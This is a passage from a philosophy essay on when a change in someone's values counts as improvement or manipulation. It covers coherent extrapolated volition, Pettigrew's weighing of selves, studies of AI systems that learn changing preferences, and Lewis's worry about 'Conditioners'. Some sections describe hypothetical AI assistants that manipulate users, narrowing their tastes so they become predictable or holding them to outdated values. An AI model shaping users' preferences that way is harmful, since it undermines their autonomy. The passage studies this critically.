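Another approach is to compare the new value with what the person would want under better conditions. Brandt's repeated exposure to the facts and Smith's search for coherence are both examples of such conditions. In a more ambitious version, Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were.

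In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond he wants is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would give him box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they reflected more, and applies it to everybody. The word "coherent" means that the AI should act where people's idealised wishes agree, and hold back where they conflict or where it can't reliably predict them.

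Yudkowsky was writing about what an AI should do, but the same idea can also test whether a change in someone's values is a revision. By this test, Ruth's friend has helped her if a wiser Ruth would also care less about rank. The test permits things that Ammann's criteria forbid. If the wiser Ruth would approve of the drug, the test might even allow the colleague to put it in her coffee. Someone must also decide which part of a person to idealise, which is Dai's question about the number theorist and his unconscious master.

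The result may also depend on the order in which the person hears the arguments. Suppose Ruth's desire for rank starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The argument that standing is relative moves her halfway from her current level to 0. The argument that competition improves teaching moves her halfway to 10. If she hears the argument against rank first, she goes down to 2.5 and then up to 6.25. If she hears it second, she goes up to 7.5 and then down to 3.75. If she keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, her desire never settles and ends up alternating between about 3.3 and 6.7, depending on which one she heard last.

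Real people may be less suggestible than this. Someone who thought faster could also keep both arguments in mind and weigh them together, so that their order no longer mattered. But the first argument may change how she weighs the second. If Ruth has already come to despise competition, she may not count better exam results in its favour. To avoid choosing one order arbitrarily, an AI could simulate Ruth hearing the arguments in many orders and rely only on conclusions that all the simulated Ruths reached. They would probably agree that severe pain is bad, but they might well disagree about rank, and then the procedure wouldn't show whether her friend had improved her values.

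### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves who may value different things, rather than looking for one idealised self. He worked out this approach while deciding whether to adopt a child. The present self decides for now, but its decisions affect future selves, so it owes their values some weight. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

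Suppose Ruth could move to a village school where she expects to stop caring about rank. Each version of her might score the two lives as follows, where the future Ruth in each row is the one who would live that life:

| | Past Ruth | Present Ruth | Future Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Move | 3 | 5 | 10 |

If she gives her past self a tenth of the weight, her present self five tenths and her future self four tenths, staying scores 7.1 and moving scores 6.8. If she instead gives her present self three tenths and her future self six tenths, staying still scores 7.1 but moving scores 7.8. Pettigrew thinks her duties to her other selves rule out some weightings but allow more than one. So a person may choose a life she doesn't currently want, whereas a utility maximiser gives all the weight to its present goals.

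This account makes sense of people who decide to have a child without much wanting one. It is less useful for ruling out manipulation, because a contented future self raises a choice's score no matter what made her contented. If a cult could make Ruth blissfully happy, her future score for joining might be so high that almost any weighting would favour it. Pettigrew uses the same account to judge nudges, where the danger is greater because somebody else chooses which future self to bring about. We could refuse to count selves produced by illegitimate processes, but that would require something like Ammann's criteria.

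### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Engineers who train AI systems to do what people want face a similar problem, because what people want can change from one day to the next. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, such as their years on the waiting list, how many children depended on them and how much they drank before their diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session.

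Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, these participants changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some seemed to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken short cuts. An AI system should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices could look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that such systems need information about people's reasons as well as their choices. The error rate of their own models, which used only the choices, was between 5 and 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least consistent participants than for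 the 147 most consistent.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that asks users for reasons. Users look at examples of an AI agent's behaviour and judge, for example, whether it is being respectful. A language model then guesses what they are basing their judgements on and suggests other things they might consider. Users can start again if this changes their minds, and the system goes ahead once they confirm that their view is settled. In two studies with 30 people in total, it predicted users' judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than a similar system that didn't prompt them to reflect. But users made those judgements after their conversations with the system, which may have revealed what they already thought or given them the views it then predicted.

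Reasons could also help to show whether a change is an improvement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a new value may be better than an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it. For example, someone whose honesty and tact conflict might come to value respect for the person she is talking to, which explains when honesty matters and when tact does. An AI built on this idea could help Ruth to see that she wants her teaching to be good rather than highly ranked, provided she recognised this as a correction. But that condition may not rule out manipulation, because a member of Elsa's cult would probably also say that she used to overlook the importance of jazz.

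Ammann is particularly worried about systems that both predict and influence what people want. In *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, she imagines an AI assistant that gets better at ordering someone's dinner by gradually narrowing his tastes to burgers and fries. This could happen without anyone intending it. A reader replied that such systems won't always make people more predictable, since clickbait can make them less so, and proposed judging an assistant's influence by the values the person would have had without it. That test would protect Ruth from an assistant that made her love whatever was easiest to provide, but it might also block a change she would have been grateful for and would never have made alone.

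Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a similar comparison part of a broader proposal. They would let an AI system try to improve people's lives only within five limits:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper values.
- She should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences shouldn't end up too far from where they would have been under some baseline, either at any one time or in total.
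- It shouldn't make her more mistaken about facts that shape what she wants.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The second limit alone wouldn't stop indoctrination, because the system would consult the preferences she had at the end. The limit on influence would stop a sudden conversion, but it could also stop an AI from doing what Ruth's friend did in one lunch. The limits might still allow an assistant to change her gradually if it never misled her about the facts. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. They concede that no intervention isn't a good enough baseline when a person is already heading towards addiction or violence.

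Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, are concerned with the opposite danger, that a loyal assistant might stop people from changing. They simulated a thousand people whose assistants learned what they used to value and pulled them back towards it. Meanwhile, the values that worked best in their society kept drifting. In the simplest version, with one user and a steady drift, the user's values lag behind by

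(α + λ) / (λ × w) × drift per step

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and w is how quickly the user learns from the surroundings. With no pull and a w of 0.05, the user is 20 steps behind. With α and λ both at 0.1, the default in the simulations, the user is 40 steps behind.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the assistant should pull less hard, and update its picture of the user faster, when the user has fallen far behind their surroundings. This would permit much more change than a limit on influence would. But the assistant would have to know which values suit the surroundings, and those aren't always good. In a school obsessed with exam results, it might leave Ruth freer to become more competitive. They acknowledge that resisting one's society can be a moral necessity and say they aren't making ethical claims. They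 tested their proposal only on simulated people.

### Changing motives directly

Argument may never weaken innate drives much, but drugs already weaken some of them. Naltrexone makes drinking less rewarding for some people with alcohol problems, and doctors give some sex offenders drugs that reduce their sexual desire. Future drugs, brain implants or genetic changes might affect social motives such as the wish for rank or the fear of disapproval.

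The case for altering harmful motives is fairly strong when the person wants to be rid of them. A man who is attracted to children and horrified by it has nothing to gain from keeping the desire, and children would be safer without it. Leaving him alone wouldn't make his motives more his own, since he didn't choose them. A weaker wish for rank might also help everyone at Ruth's school, because the teachers could stop working the extra hours that leave their ranks unchanged. They would all need to change together, though, or those who stayed ambitious would get the promotions.

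The wish for rank may also be hard to remove without affecting other motives. If Byrnes is right, the drive that makes people enjoy admiration also makes them proud of keeping promises when nobody is looking. If Ruth took a drug to stop caring about the teaching prize, she might also stop caring about letting people down.

C. S. Lewis was more worried about who would control such changes. In *The Abolition of Man*, lectures he gave in 1943, he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. If one generation learned to set the motives of its descendants, they would have less power, because they would want whatever their "Conditioners" had decided they should want. Lewis compared traditional teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry-keepers, who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing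 about.

Lewis also thought that Conditioners who had rejected traditional morality would have nothing to guide them except their own impulses. This point is especially good when applied to the wish for status, since people who set out to remove that wish from everyone else might be acting on it themselves.

In an essay on AI and the future of human values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Lewis's warning seriously but rejects part of his argument. Lewis believed that without an objective moral order, shaping other people's values would be tyranny. Carlsmith replies that people who don't believe in such an order can still care about others' freedom and refuse to brainwash them. He also distinguishes changing someone who already exists from creating someone new. A new person's values have to come from somewhere, and parents influence their children's values all the time without being tyrants.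 The new person can still act freely on her values even though she didn't choose their source.

Carlsmith is right that influence alone isn't tyranny, but parents have far less power than Lewis's Conditioners. Children also hear from teachers, friends and books, and often end up disagreeing with their parents. A genetic change that weakened a child's desire for status would be different, because the child couldn't refuse it and might pass it on to her own children.

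The main reason to keep changes reversible is that people have often been wrong about which motives are harmful. Until the 1970s, American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and some tried to remove it with electric shocks. If they had found a permanent treatment that worked, many of their patients might have said afterwards that they were glad of it.

Reversibility has drawbacks too. An alcoholic may want a permanent change because he knows he would undo a temporary one on a bad evening. He has a good claim to it if he has felt the same way for years and has already tried a version that wears off. There is less reason to risk a permanent change to the wish for rank, which ruins fewer lives. If people did start taking a drug to curb that wish, it would help if some of their friends and colleagues didn't, because those not taking it might notice losses that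 the others no longer minded.
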